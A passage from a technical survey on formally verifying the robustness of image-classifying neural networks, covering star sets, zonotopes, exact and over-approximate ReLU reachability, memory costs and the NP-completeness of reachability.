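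This saving shortens running times. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, exact analysis with star sets was on average more than 70 times faster than the same group's earlier method based on polyhedra, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). However, checking whether a particular image belongs to the set is harder with a star set, because it requires solving a linear program to find suitable weights, while a list of inequalities needs only arithmetic.

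Two simpler descriptions trade accuracy for speed. A box gives each coordinate its own lower and upper bound. A zonotope has a centre and generators like a star set, but its only inequalities are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, and the range of coordinate $i$ is $c_i$ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row $V_i$, so finding it needs no linear program. However, every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The pentagon in the running example isn't symmetric, so it isn't a zonotope, although the square it comes from is. An exact method uses half-space cuts to separate the cases of a ReLU, so this limitation matters as soon as the network has a ReLU.

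Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2019), in *AI2*, compare the descriptions on four points in the plane, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, under the map

$$y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

The aim is to prove $y_1 \ge -2$. For the four points, and for the smallest polytope around them, the minimum of $y_1$ is $-1$. The smallest box is $0 \le x_1 \le 2$, $1 \le x_2 \le 3$. It includes the corner $(0, 3)$, where $y_1 = -3$, so the proof fails. The points also lie in the zonotope

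$$\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 2\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_1\begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_2\begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_3\begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

on which $y_1 = 0.5\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 0.5\alpha_3$. The minimum is $-2$, which is just enough.

| Description | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Range of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of inequalities | exact, but may require eliminating variables | exact, one more inequality | two linear programs |
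| Box | usually only an enclosure | usually only an enclosure | stored directly |
| Zonotope | exact | usually only an enclosure | a sum of absolute values |
| Star set | exact | exact, one more inequality | two linear programs |

The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu extend the zonotope with linear equations on the weights and a second group of weights that can only be $-1$ or $1$. Each choice of these two-valued weights gives one convex piece, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe a union of polytopes, such as the L-shaped output of a ReLU layer. Computing exact ranges then requires mixed-integer programs, which are generally much harder to solve than linear ones. A star set is always convex, so a method that uses star sets stores a union as a list of star sets.

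### Perturbations that give linear input sets

If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the set of possible images is a box. The ImageStar for this box has the original image as its anchor and one generator per pixel value, with a 1 in that value's position and zeros elsewhere. The weights satisfy $-\varepsilon \le \alpha_i \le \varepsilon$, with tighter bounds where needed to keep pixel values within their legal range.

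Brightening affects only pixels that are already bright. Gehr and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1 and let each pixel above $1 - \delta$ take any value between its current value and 1. In one of their images of an 8, 84 pixels are above this threshold when $\delta = 0.085$. With 64-bit pixel values, the resulting set contains more than $10^{1154}$ distinct images, but a single zonotope describes it exactly.

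Tran and colleagues keep the name "brightening attack" in their tests on handwritten digits, but their version darkens. On a scale of 0 to 255, every pixel with a value $x_i \ge d$ may take any new value

$$0 \le x_i' \le \delta x_i.$$

An ImageStar for this set can use the picture with all the attacked pixels set to zero as its anchor, plus one generator per attacked pixel. The attack affects 15 pixels on average when the threshold $d$ is 250 and 25 when it is 240, so the ImageStar has few generators. With $\delta = 0.01$, a pixel of value 250 ends up between 0 and 2.5, so the attacked pixels are almost black in every picture in the set. The set excludes the original picture and any picture in which those pixels have darkened by only half. A proof that covered every degree of darkening would need the larger set $0 \le x_i' \le x_i$.

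A uniform change of contrast and brightness replaces every pixel value $x_i$ by $\mu x_i + \nu$. Since the result is linear in $\mu$ and $\nu$, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) encode it with two variables in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*. The corresponding ImageStar has two generators, the image itself and an image of all ones, regardless of image size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also explain why a plain bound on every pixel is a poor substitute. In one of their examples, the distance from the original digit is 17.16 for a brightened copy but only 16.02 for a copy covered in random noise. A pixel bound wide enough to include the brightened copy also includes the noisy one, so the network would have to classify both correctly.

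For the large VGG networks, Tran and colleagues use a piece of the line from a photograph to an adversarial example. They take a photograph $x_0$ of a bell pepper and use the attack algorithm DeepFool to find a nearby image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the network misclassifies. The input set is

$$\big\{\, x_0 + (l + \alpha)(x_{\text{adv}} - x_0) \;:\; 0 \le \alpha \le \delta_{\max} \,\big\},$$

where $l$ is the fraction of the attack already applied. This is an ImageStar with a single generator, $x_{\text{adv}} - x_0$, even though it can change every pixel of the photograph. It is also extremely short. A typical choice is $l = 0.98$ with $\delta_{\max} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$. If the attack changes some pixel by 10 levels out of 255, the value of that pixel varies across the set by two millionths of a level. A proof on such a set says something about one point on the way to the adversarial example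 and its immediate surroundings along that line, and nothing about other directions.

### Perturbations that do not

The easiest polytope to put around a Euclidean ball is a box, but the box includes points far outside the ball. The smallest box around a ball of radius $r$ has corners at distance $r\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image, this distance is $28r$.

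Rotations bend the set in a different way. To rotate an image of side $H$ by an angle $\theta$, one traces each pixel $(i, j)$ of the new image back to the point it came from:

$$i' = \tfrac{H}{2} + \big(i - \tfrac{H}{2}\big)\cos\theta + \big(j - \tfrac{H}{2}\big)\sin\theta, \qquad j' = \tfrac{H}{2} - \big(i - \tfrac{H}{2}\big)\sin\theta + \big(j - \tfrac{H}{2}\big)\cos\theta.$$

This point usually lies between pixels, so its value is a weighted average of the pixels around it:

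$$p_{i,j}(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\, \max(0,\, 1 - |i' - k|)\, \max(0,\, 1 - |j' - l|).$$

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas for networks that detect runways during landing. A pixel's value depends on $\theta$ through products of sines and cosines, and the rotated images form a curve in the space of all images. The curve isn't convex, because the average of a picture turned ten degrees left and the same picture turned ten degrees right is a double exposure, not a rotated picture.

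Cohen and colleagues consider the exact set intractable and enclose it. For every pixel they look for two straight lines that bound its value over the whole range of angles,

$$\underline{A}_{i,j}\,\theta + \underline{B}_{i,j} \;\le\; p_{i,j}(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{A}_{i,j}\,\theta + \overline{B}_{i,j}.$$

Their method, which improves on an earlier one called DeepG, computes the rotated image at a sample of angles and fits a line just below each pixel's sampled values. Between samples, the true value may fall below this line. A bound on how fast the gap between the value and the line can change with the angle limits how far the value can fall, and shifting the line down by that much makes it a valid lower bound throughout the range of angles. The upper line works the same way. Both bounds are linear in the pixel value and $\theta$ together, so the enclosure is an ImageStar whose predicate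 variables are $\theta$ and, for each pixel, the height of its value above the lower line.

Dividing the range of angles into short intervals and treating each one separately makes the lines fit much better. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gave the first proof of robustness under rotations with this kind of interpolation. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replace the single line on each side with piecewise linear bounds, which follow the curve more closely. Cohen and colleagues rate that approach as slow but more precise than their own method, which runs on graphics processors and is up to 526 times faster than DeepG.

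Shifting an image by whole pixels, or rescaling it by whole factors, gives a finite list of images. Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode this list with one binary variable per possible shift or factor, exactly one of which must equal 1. A shift of at most one pixel in each direction gives nine images, and running the network on each would be enough to check them all, without any set. The encoding becomes useful when they also allow a small independent change to every pixel, to cover shifts by fractions of a pixel. The input set is then a union of nine boxes.

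Changes to any $k$ pixels also give a union of boxes, one for each choice of the $k$ pixels, and here the union is far too large to go through. For $k = 5$ and a picture of 784 pixels there are

$$\binom{784}{5} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{12}$$

choices, as Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, point out. At one millisecond per box, checking them all would take about 77 years.

Larger boxes can cover many choices at once. If the network is robust when 30 particular pixels all vary freely, it is also robust for each of the 142,506 ways of picking five of them. A collection of such blocks that contains every possible choice of five pixels is called a covering design. It needs at least 17 million blocks of 30 pixels, and larger blocks reduce the number but are harder to prove robust. A single calculation can bound the scores over all the choices, but Deng and colleagues report that these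 bounds are too loose when $k$ is large. Their method requires a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a given group, tries to prove robustness for that case, and divides the case further if the attempt fails. With five changed pixels, it settles 87.2% of their test cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, against 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool. All of these networks classify small images, of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

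### Layers that map an ImageStar to an ImageStar

Suppose a layer has the form $L(x) = L_0(x) + \beta$, where $L_0$ is linear and $\beta$ is a constant. By the rule for affine maps,

$$L\Big(c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big) = L(c) + \sum_i \alpha_i L_0(v_i)$$

for any weights $\alpha$. Every $\alpha$ with $C\alpha \le d$ gives an image in the input set and its output, and every output arises in this way. So the reachable set of the layer is exactly the ImageStar with anchor $L(c)$, generators $L_0(v_1), \dots, L_0(v_m)$ and the original inequalities $C\alpha \le d$.

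Tran and colleagues prove this separately for four kinds of layer, which differ only in what $L_0$ and $\beta$ are.

For a convolution, $\beta$ is the bias. The anchor goes through the layer as usual, and each generator goes through with the bias set to zero. Padding with zeros is linear, so it applies to both the anchor and the generators. The stride only determines where the filter is applied.

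Average pooling has no bias, so the anchor and the generators go through the same operation. Zhang and Xu treat it as a convolution with equal filter weights that sum to 1.

Batch normalisation, which many networks use to keep the values in each channel on a similar scale, computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel over the training data, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once training is over all of these are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by $a = \gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}$ and adds $\beta - a\mu$. The generators are multiplied by $a$, and only the anchor also receives the constant. (During training the mean and variance depend on the images in the current batch, and the layer is not affine.)

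Writing an array as a vector only rearranges its entries, so a fully connected layer turns the anchor into $Wc + b$ and each generator into $Wv_i$.

In the running example the filter has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ and the bias is $-1$. The anchor is the original image, and its convolution is already familiar from the first section. Convolving the two generators without the bias gives the other two matrices in

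$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \alpha_2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 + \alpha_1 & 2 - \alpha_1\\ -1 & 1 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\end{pmatrix},$$

with $-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1$ as before. Substituting $\alpha_1 = u - 2$ and $\alpha_2 = v - 1$ recovers the set $R_1$ of the previous section. If the generators had received the bias too, each output would contain the term $-1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ instead of $-1$, and the set would be wrong.

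Shared predicate variables matter even before the first ReLU. Suppose that average pooling, with a window one pixel high and two wide, came directly after this convolution. The top row would give

$$\tfrac12\big((3 + \alpha_1) + (2 - \alpha_1)\big) = 2.5,$$

a constant. A box would record only that the first value lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, and would conclude that their average can be anything from 1.5 to 3.5.

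A variant of the network with one varying pixel is small enough to follow through the nonlinear layers. The filter now has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, while the bias, stride and padding stay the same. The input set and its convolution are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2\\ 1 & 2 + \alpha & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \alpha\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha & 1\\ -\alpha & \alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

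At the top left, for example, the filter computes $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 0 + (2 + \alpha)\cdot 1 - 1 = \alpha$. Three of the four outputs range from $-1$ to $1$, but not independently. The reachable set is a line segment in four-dimensional space, and the two values in the left column always add up to zero. These three outputs are unstable pixels, since each is negative for some images and positive for others, and the ReLU layer that follows must handle them.

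### The equivalent matrix

Zhang and Xu write the mostly zero matrix of a convolution as a product of two: one inserts the zeros of the padding, and the other contains copies of the filter weights, shifted to match each position of the filter. For the main running example, which has no padding, numbering the pixels row by row gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}
1 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
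0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre pixel is number 5, so the fifth column, $(1, -1, 0, 1)$, contains the entries of its transformed generator. The matrix lets any method for fully connected networks handle a convolutional network.

On large images the matrix is very large, and nearly all its entries are zero. The first layer of VGG16 turns a colour image of $224 \times 224$ pixels into an array with 64 channels, using filters of $3 \times 3$ pixels. Its matrix has about 3.2 million rows and 150,528 columns, or roughly 480 billion entries, of which at most 27 in each row are nonzero. Storing only the nonzero entries still takes up to 87 million numbers, although the layer has 1,728 different filter weights. An ImageStar method does not need to build the matrix, because it can run the ordinary convolution on the anchor and the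 generators. NNV does this with routines from an existing image-processing library. A set with $m$ generators needs $m + 1$ runs of the layer, so the VGG line segments need two.

### Memory

The generators also have to fit in memory, and each one is as large as the array the layer produces. Tran and colleagues give the example of an ImageStar with 100 generators entering the second convolutional layer of VGG19, and estimate that it needs about 2.4 GB. The array has $224 \times 224 \times 64 = 3{,}211{,}264$ numbers, and at eight bytes per number the generators take

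$$3{,}211{,}264 \times 100 \times 8 = 2{,}569{,}011{,}200 \text{ bytes}.$$

This is 2.57 GB if a gigabyte is $10^9$ bytes, or 2.39 GB if it is $2^{30}$ bytes, which agrees with their figure. The anchor adds another 1%.

A hundred generators is not many for an array of this size, because the over-approximate treatment of a ReLU layer adds one generator for each unstable pixel, and 100 pixels are only 0.003% of the array. If 1% of the pixels were unstable, the new generators would take about 825 GB. Storing only the nonzero entries and their positions would save memory at first, because each new generator starts with a single nonzero pixel, but every later convolution spreads it over more of the array. Exact analysis divides the set at a ReLU layer instead of adding generators, so its memory use depends on how many sets it has to keep.

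The input set alone can exceed the available memory. Allowing every value in a $224 \times 224$ colour photograph to vary independently requires 150,528 generators. Stored in full, they occupy 181 GB before the first layer and about 3.9 TB after it. The line segment towards an adversarial example has one generator of 1.2 MB, which grows to 26 MB after the first layer. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set, more than the size of the network, determines whether an analysis is feasible, and they expect this to hold for every method they know.

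## ReLU layers: splitting the set or enclosing it

A ReLU layer sets negative pixels to zero. A pixel that is never negative in a set of images stays unchanged, and one that is never positive becomes zero in every image. Both changes are affine, so an ImageStar handles them exactly. Unstable pixels, which are negative in some images and positive in others, are harder to handle. One can either split the set at each unstable pixel, which is exact but produces more and more sets, or enclose both cases in a single larger convex set.

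### The exact step

Tran and colleagues take the pixels one at a time. In an ImageStar with anchor $c$, generator matrix $V$ and inequalities $C\alpha \le d$, pixel $i$ has the value $x_i = c_i + V_i\alpha$. If the pixel is unstable, the step cuts the star in two:

$$\Theta^+:\; C\alpha \le d,\;\; -V_i\alpha \le c_i, \qquad\qquad \Theta^-:\; C\alpha \le d,\;\; V_i\alpha \le -c_i.$$

In $\Theta^+$ the pixel is at least zero, so the anchor and generators stay as they are. In $\Theta^-$ it is at most zero, so the step sets pixel $i$ to zero in the anchor and every generator. A split adds one inequality to each part but no predicate variables. The method then repeats the step for the next pixel on every resulting star.

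For instance, if $x_i = -1 + \alpha$ with $-2 \le \alpha \le 2$, the cut falls at $\alpha = 1$. Tran and colleagues use this example in the ImageStar paper, where a misprint gives the condition $\alpha \le 1$ for both parts, although the positive part needs $\alpha \ge 1$.

The variant of the running example with one varying pixel reaches the ReLU layer as

$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha & 1\\ -\alpha & \alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

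Three pixels are unstable, which allows $2^3 = 8$ sign patterns. Splitting at the top-left pixel gives one part with $\alpha \ge 0$ and one with $\alpha \le 0$. In the first part the bottom-left pixel is never positive and the bottom-right pixel is never negative, so neither needs another split. In the second part the signs are the other way round. The exact reachable set is therefore the union of two stars:

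$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \alpha\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\;\; 0 \le \alpha \le 1, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \alpha\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\;\; -1 \le \alpha \le 0.$$

The other six patterns allow at most the single value $\alpha = 0$, whose output already belongs to both stars. A program detects this only if it updates the pixel ranges after each split. The algorithm in the 2019 star-set paper computes the ranges once, before the first split. A literal implementation would return eight stars here, six of them empty or reduced to a point, though their union would still be correct.

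### How many stars occur

When $N$ pixels are unstable, the exact step can produce $2^N$ stars. The worst case for a whole network is also $2^N$, where $N$ is the total number of ReLUs. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks need far fewer stars. One of them has 300 ReLUs, so its worst case is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ stars, but its exact reachable set consisted of 421 stars for one of the input sets that Tran and colleagues tested.

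Geometry explains much of the difference. Each unstable pixel changes sign where $V_i\alpha = -c_i$, which is a hyperplane in the space of the predicate variables. If there are $m$ variables, $N$ hyperplanes divide this space into at most

$$\binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{m}$$

regions, and each region gives one star. With a single variable, as on a line segment between two images, the bound is $N + 1$. A thousand unstable pixels then give at most 1,001 stars instead of $2^{1000}$, and with two variables at most 500,501. The bound reaches $2^N$ only when there are at least as many variables as unstable pixels. It applies to one layer, and later layers can cut every piece again.

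The number of output sets also grows with the width of the input set, because a larger set crosses more hyperplanes. Yang and colleagues varied the three colour values of one pixel in a small photograph. They obtained 42,931 output sets when each value could change by 0.02, and 2,722,864 when it could change by 0.10. The volume of the input set grew 125-fold and the number of output sets grew 63-fold.

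### Why no exact method escapes the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a solver for ReLU networks and argued that the problem it solves is NP-complete. Given a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input that meets the conditions produces an output that also meets them. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) confirmed the result but found gaps in both halves of the original proof.

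One half of the proof is showing that the problem belongs to NP, meaning every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these states are fixed, the network is affine, and a single linear program determines whether a suitable input exists. The problem therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Each list corresponds to one possible star in the exact method.

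The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The proof translates 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause contains a true term. With 1 for true and 0 for false, $1 - x$ negates a variable, and

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

equals 1 exactly when at least one of the three terms is true. The network adds up these values, and the formula has a solution exactly when the sum can equal the number of clauses.

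The catch is that linear inequalities can confine an input to the interval from 0 to 1 but not to its two ends. Katz and colleagues had added a component that was supposed to reject the values in between, but it let all of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

$$z = \max\big(0,\, \tfrac12 - x\big) + \max\big(0,\, x - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and required $z = 0$ in the output condition. (Katz and colleagues fixed this half in a different way in an extended version of their paper.)

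The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the expanded version of the article, adds that ReLU activations alone are enough to make the problem NP-hard, and that it stays in NP for every piecewise linear activation. So unless P equals NP, no exact method can run in polynomial time on all networks.

Methods can still save work on typical cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) puts the worst case at $2^U$ combinations for $U$ unstable neurons, so each neuron that a tighter range shows to be stable halves that number. Reluplex avoids many splits by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input and correcting the mismatch later. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver splits a ReLU only when it has to. But Reluplex looks for one input that satisfies the conditions, whereas the exact star method constructs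 the whole output set and has to split wherever a ReLU bends the set.

### Other ways to store the exact set

A star-set method generally has to solve linear programs to find out whether a pixel is unstable. Yang and colleagues avoid this by representing the set as a list of corners with a face lattice, which records how edges and faces fit together. If the pixel is positive at some corners and negative at others, the set needs splitting. The split adds a new corner, where the pixel is zero, on every edge that joins a positive corner to a negative one, and it cuts every face that contains such an edge. The new faces fit together in the same way as the old ones they come from, so the program can copy that part of the record. It then divides the old faces between the two parts of the set and sets the pixel to zero at all corners of the negative part.

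In the running example, the input set is a segment with endpoints $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The top-left pixel has opposite signs at the two endpoints, so the method cuts the segment at $\alpha = 0$. After each split, the method checks for pixels that still cross zero, and here it finds none.

This works well when few pixels vary. A box with $m$ varying values has $2^m$ corners and $3^m$ faces of all dimensions, counting corners and the box itself. That is 27 faces for one colour pixel, which has three values, but about 3.5 billion for 20 values. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) introduced the technique for fully connected networks and identified its weakness, the complexity of the lattice in high dimensions.

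Hybrid zonotopes take the opposite approach and keep all the pieces in one set. The output of the running example can be written as

$$\begin{pmatrix} t_1 & 1\\ t_2 & t_1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le t_1 \le \frac{1+s}{2}, \qquad 0 \le t_2 \le \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad s \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

If $s = 1$, then $t_2$ must be zero and $t_1$ is free, which is the first exact star. If $s = -1$, the roles are reversed and the result is the second star. A hybrid zonotope allows only equations between its weights, so let $t_1 = (1+\xi_1)/2$ and $t_2 = (1+\xi_2)/2$, and turn the two upper bounds into

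$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 = s - 1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = -s - 1,$$

with every $\xi$ between $-1$ and $1$. The two stars have become one set with four continuous weights, one binary weight and two equations.

The size of such a description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the mixed-integer programs that answer questions about the set can still take exponential time. Zhang and Xu avoid some of these programs by computing the pixel ranges with bound propagation, and they keep the set small by first deleting neurons with little influence. They delete a neuron if the width of its output range, multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, is no greater than a tolerance. Even a tolerance of zero removes every neuron that the range analysis shows to be always off. In a network for small photographs, with a positive tolerance and each input value allowed to vary by 0.001, they kept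 3,295 of 62,464 neurons.

### The triangle

The over-approximate method never splits. Suppose a pixel $x$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, and let $\beta$ stand for its value after the ReLU. The graph of the function consists of two segments, one from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and one from $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. Its two lower sides give $\beta \ge 0$ and $\beta \ge x$. The third side runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. It rises by $u$ over a distance of $u - l$, so its slope is $u/(u-l)$, and the complete description is

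$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge x, \qquad \beta \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

To add the third inequality to a star, substitute $x = c_i + V_i\alpha$ and move the predicate variables to the left:

$$\beta - \frac{u}{u-l}\,V_i\alpha \;\le\; \frac{u\,(c_i - l)}{u - l}.$$

The 2019 star-set paper of Tran and colleagues states the inequality correctly but expands it wrongly in the algorithm, giving the right-hand side as $ul(1 - c_i)/(u - l)$. Anyone who implements the printed line will get false proofs. For the pixel $-1 + \alpha$ with $-2 \le \alpha \le 2$, we have $l = -3$, $u = 1$ and $c_i = -1$. The correct right-hand side is $0.5$, so that $\beta \le 0.5 + 0.25\alpha$, as in the ImageStar paper. The printed formula gives $-1.5$, which would require $\beta$ to be both at most $-1$ and at least $0$. No point satisfies both conditions, so the output set would be empty and therefore contain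 no misclassification.

After adding the inequalities, the method sets pixel $i$ to zero in the anchor and all existing generators. It then adds a generator, with weight $\beta$, that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Each unstable pixel adds one variable and three inequalities. If all $N$ ReLUs of a network are unstable, the result is still a single star, with $N$ more variables and $3N$ more inequalities than the input set.

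In the running example all three unstable pixels range from $-1$ to $1$. The over-approximate output is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \beta_1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \beta_2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \beta_3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

with eleven inequalities on the four variables $\alpha, \beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$:

$$\begin{aligned}
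&-1 \le \alpha \le 1,\\
&\beta_1 \ge 0, \quad \beta_1 \ge \alpha, \quad \beta_1 \le \tfrac12(1+\alpha),\\
&\beta_2 \ge 0, \quad \beta_2 \ge -\alpha, \quad \beta_2 \le \tfrac12(1-\alpha),\\
&\beta_3 \ge 0, \quad \beta_3 \ge \alpha, \quad \beta_3 \le \tfrac12(1+\alpha).
\end{aligned}$$

The generator of $\alpha$ is now zero, but the variable has to stay because it links the other three. For example, adding the upper bounds on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ gives $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \le 1$, and 1 is the largest sum the network can produce. The star loses other relations. The network always gives the top-left and bottom-right pixels the same value, but the star allows $\beta_1 = \tfrac12$ and $\beta_3 = 0$ when $\alpha = 0$.

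### Finding the range of each pixel

Both methods need $l$ and $u$ for every pixel, and finding them all by linear programming takes too long in a large network. Tran and colleagues consider an array of $224 \times 224 \times 32$ pixels, about 1.6 million, and assume that one linear program takes a hundredth of a second. They estimate that finding the ranges for this array would take about ten hours.

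They therefore start with the quick estimate from the previous section, which shows that most pixels are stable, and solve linear programs only for the rest. If the input set is a box, the estimate is exact up to the first ReLU layer, since no inequality links the variables yet, but after that it can be too wide.

Suppose the next layer of the running example computes $\beta_1 + \beta_2 - 1.5$. The estimate allows both variables to be 1 at once and gives the range from $-1.5$ to $0.5$, so the value looks unstable. The linear programs include the constraint $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \le 1$ and give the range from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$. The value is therefore always negative, and the next ReLU sets it to zero without adding a variable.

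A relaxed star skips some or all of these linear programs and uses the estimate instead. Tran and colleagues proposed this at the end of the ImageStar paper to handle larger input sets. The result remains sound because a triangle built on a wider range contains the one built on the true range. In the example, though, the relaxed star would gain an unneeded variable and three unneeded inequalities, and a value that is always 0 would seem to reach 0.5.

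### Intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly

Other verification methods enclose the same two segments in different shapes. An interval method keeps only the range from 0 to $u$ and discards how $\beta$ depends on $x$. A zonotope method uses a parallelogram. DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues, keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides. The area of each shape is a rough measure of how much precision the method loses.

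| Enclosure | Bounds on $\beta$ | Area | Area for $l=-3$, $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | $0 \le \beta \le u$ | $u(u-l)$ | 4 |
| Zonotope | $\frac{u}{u-l}x \le \beta \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l)$ | $-lu$ | 3 |
| DeepPoly | upper side, and either $\beta \ge 0$ or $\beta \ge x$ | $\frac12(u-l)\min(u,-l)$ | 2 |
| Star set | upper side, $\beta \ge 0$ and $\beta \ge x$ | $-\frac12 lu$ | 1.5 |

A smaller area does not always lead to a better bound later in the network. In the running example, the difference $\beta_1 - \beta_3$ ranges from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ with both zonotopes and star sets. The zonotope gives looser bounds on individual pixels, since it allows values of $\beta_1$ down to $-\tfrac12$ although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

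DeepPoly drops the third inequality for speed. With exactly one lower and one upper bound per ReLU, a program can bound a score by substituting backwards through the network. To find an upper bound, it replaces each $\beta$ by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if negative. This produces a linear function of the input pixels, whose maximum over a box can be computed with just a sum. A second lower bound would leave a choice at every ReLU, and linear programming finds the best one. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that modern verifiers keep to two constraints for this reason.

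These verifiers recover part of the loss by adjusting the lower line. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the current form, $\beta \ge \lambda x$, where the verifier may choose any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The two lower sides of the triangle are the cases $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) encloses $|x|$ instead of the ReLU. For a single neuron, this gives the same triangle in different coordinates, because $\max(0,x) = \tfrac12(x + |x|)$.

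### Why the error grows with depth

The enclosure of one ReLU is often good, but a deep network nests many of them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list three sources of error. Each unstable neuron adds some slack. The enclosure treats each neuron separately, so it can miss relations between neurons in the same layer. The ranges $l$ and $u$ come from the earlier, already enlarged sets, so slack in one layer widens the triangles in the next.

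All three appear if the next layer of the running example computes $4(\beta_1 - \beta_3)$. The true value is always 0, because the two pixels are equal. The over-approximate star allows them to differ by up to $\tfrac12$ in either direction, and multiplying by 4 gives a range from $-2$ to $2$. The following ReLU therefore looks unstable and seems to output anything from 0 to 2. Later weights can magnify this false range again. For an unstable pixel, the triangle is highest above the true graph at $x = 0$, where the gap is $-lu/(u-l)$, so doubling both bounds doubles the gap.

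### A limit on treating neurons one at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex set around one ReLU over its input range, so no convex method that encloses each ReLU separately, using only that range, can be tighter. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to DeepPoly, the zonotope methods and the over-approximate star method, which reaches the limit if it computes every range by linear programming.

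To see whether the limit matters in practice, they computed the best possible relaxation of this kind for a range of ReLU networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. One network, trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits, has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack caused errors on 15.9% of the test images. The best relaxation could not prove robustness for 61.6%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit left only 34.4% unproved, so for at least 27% of the images the network is robust but no method subject to this limit can prove it.

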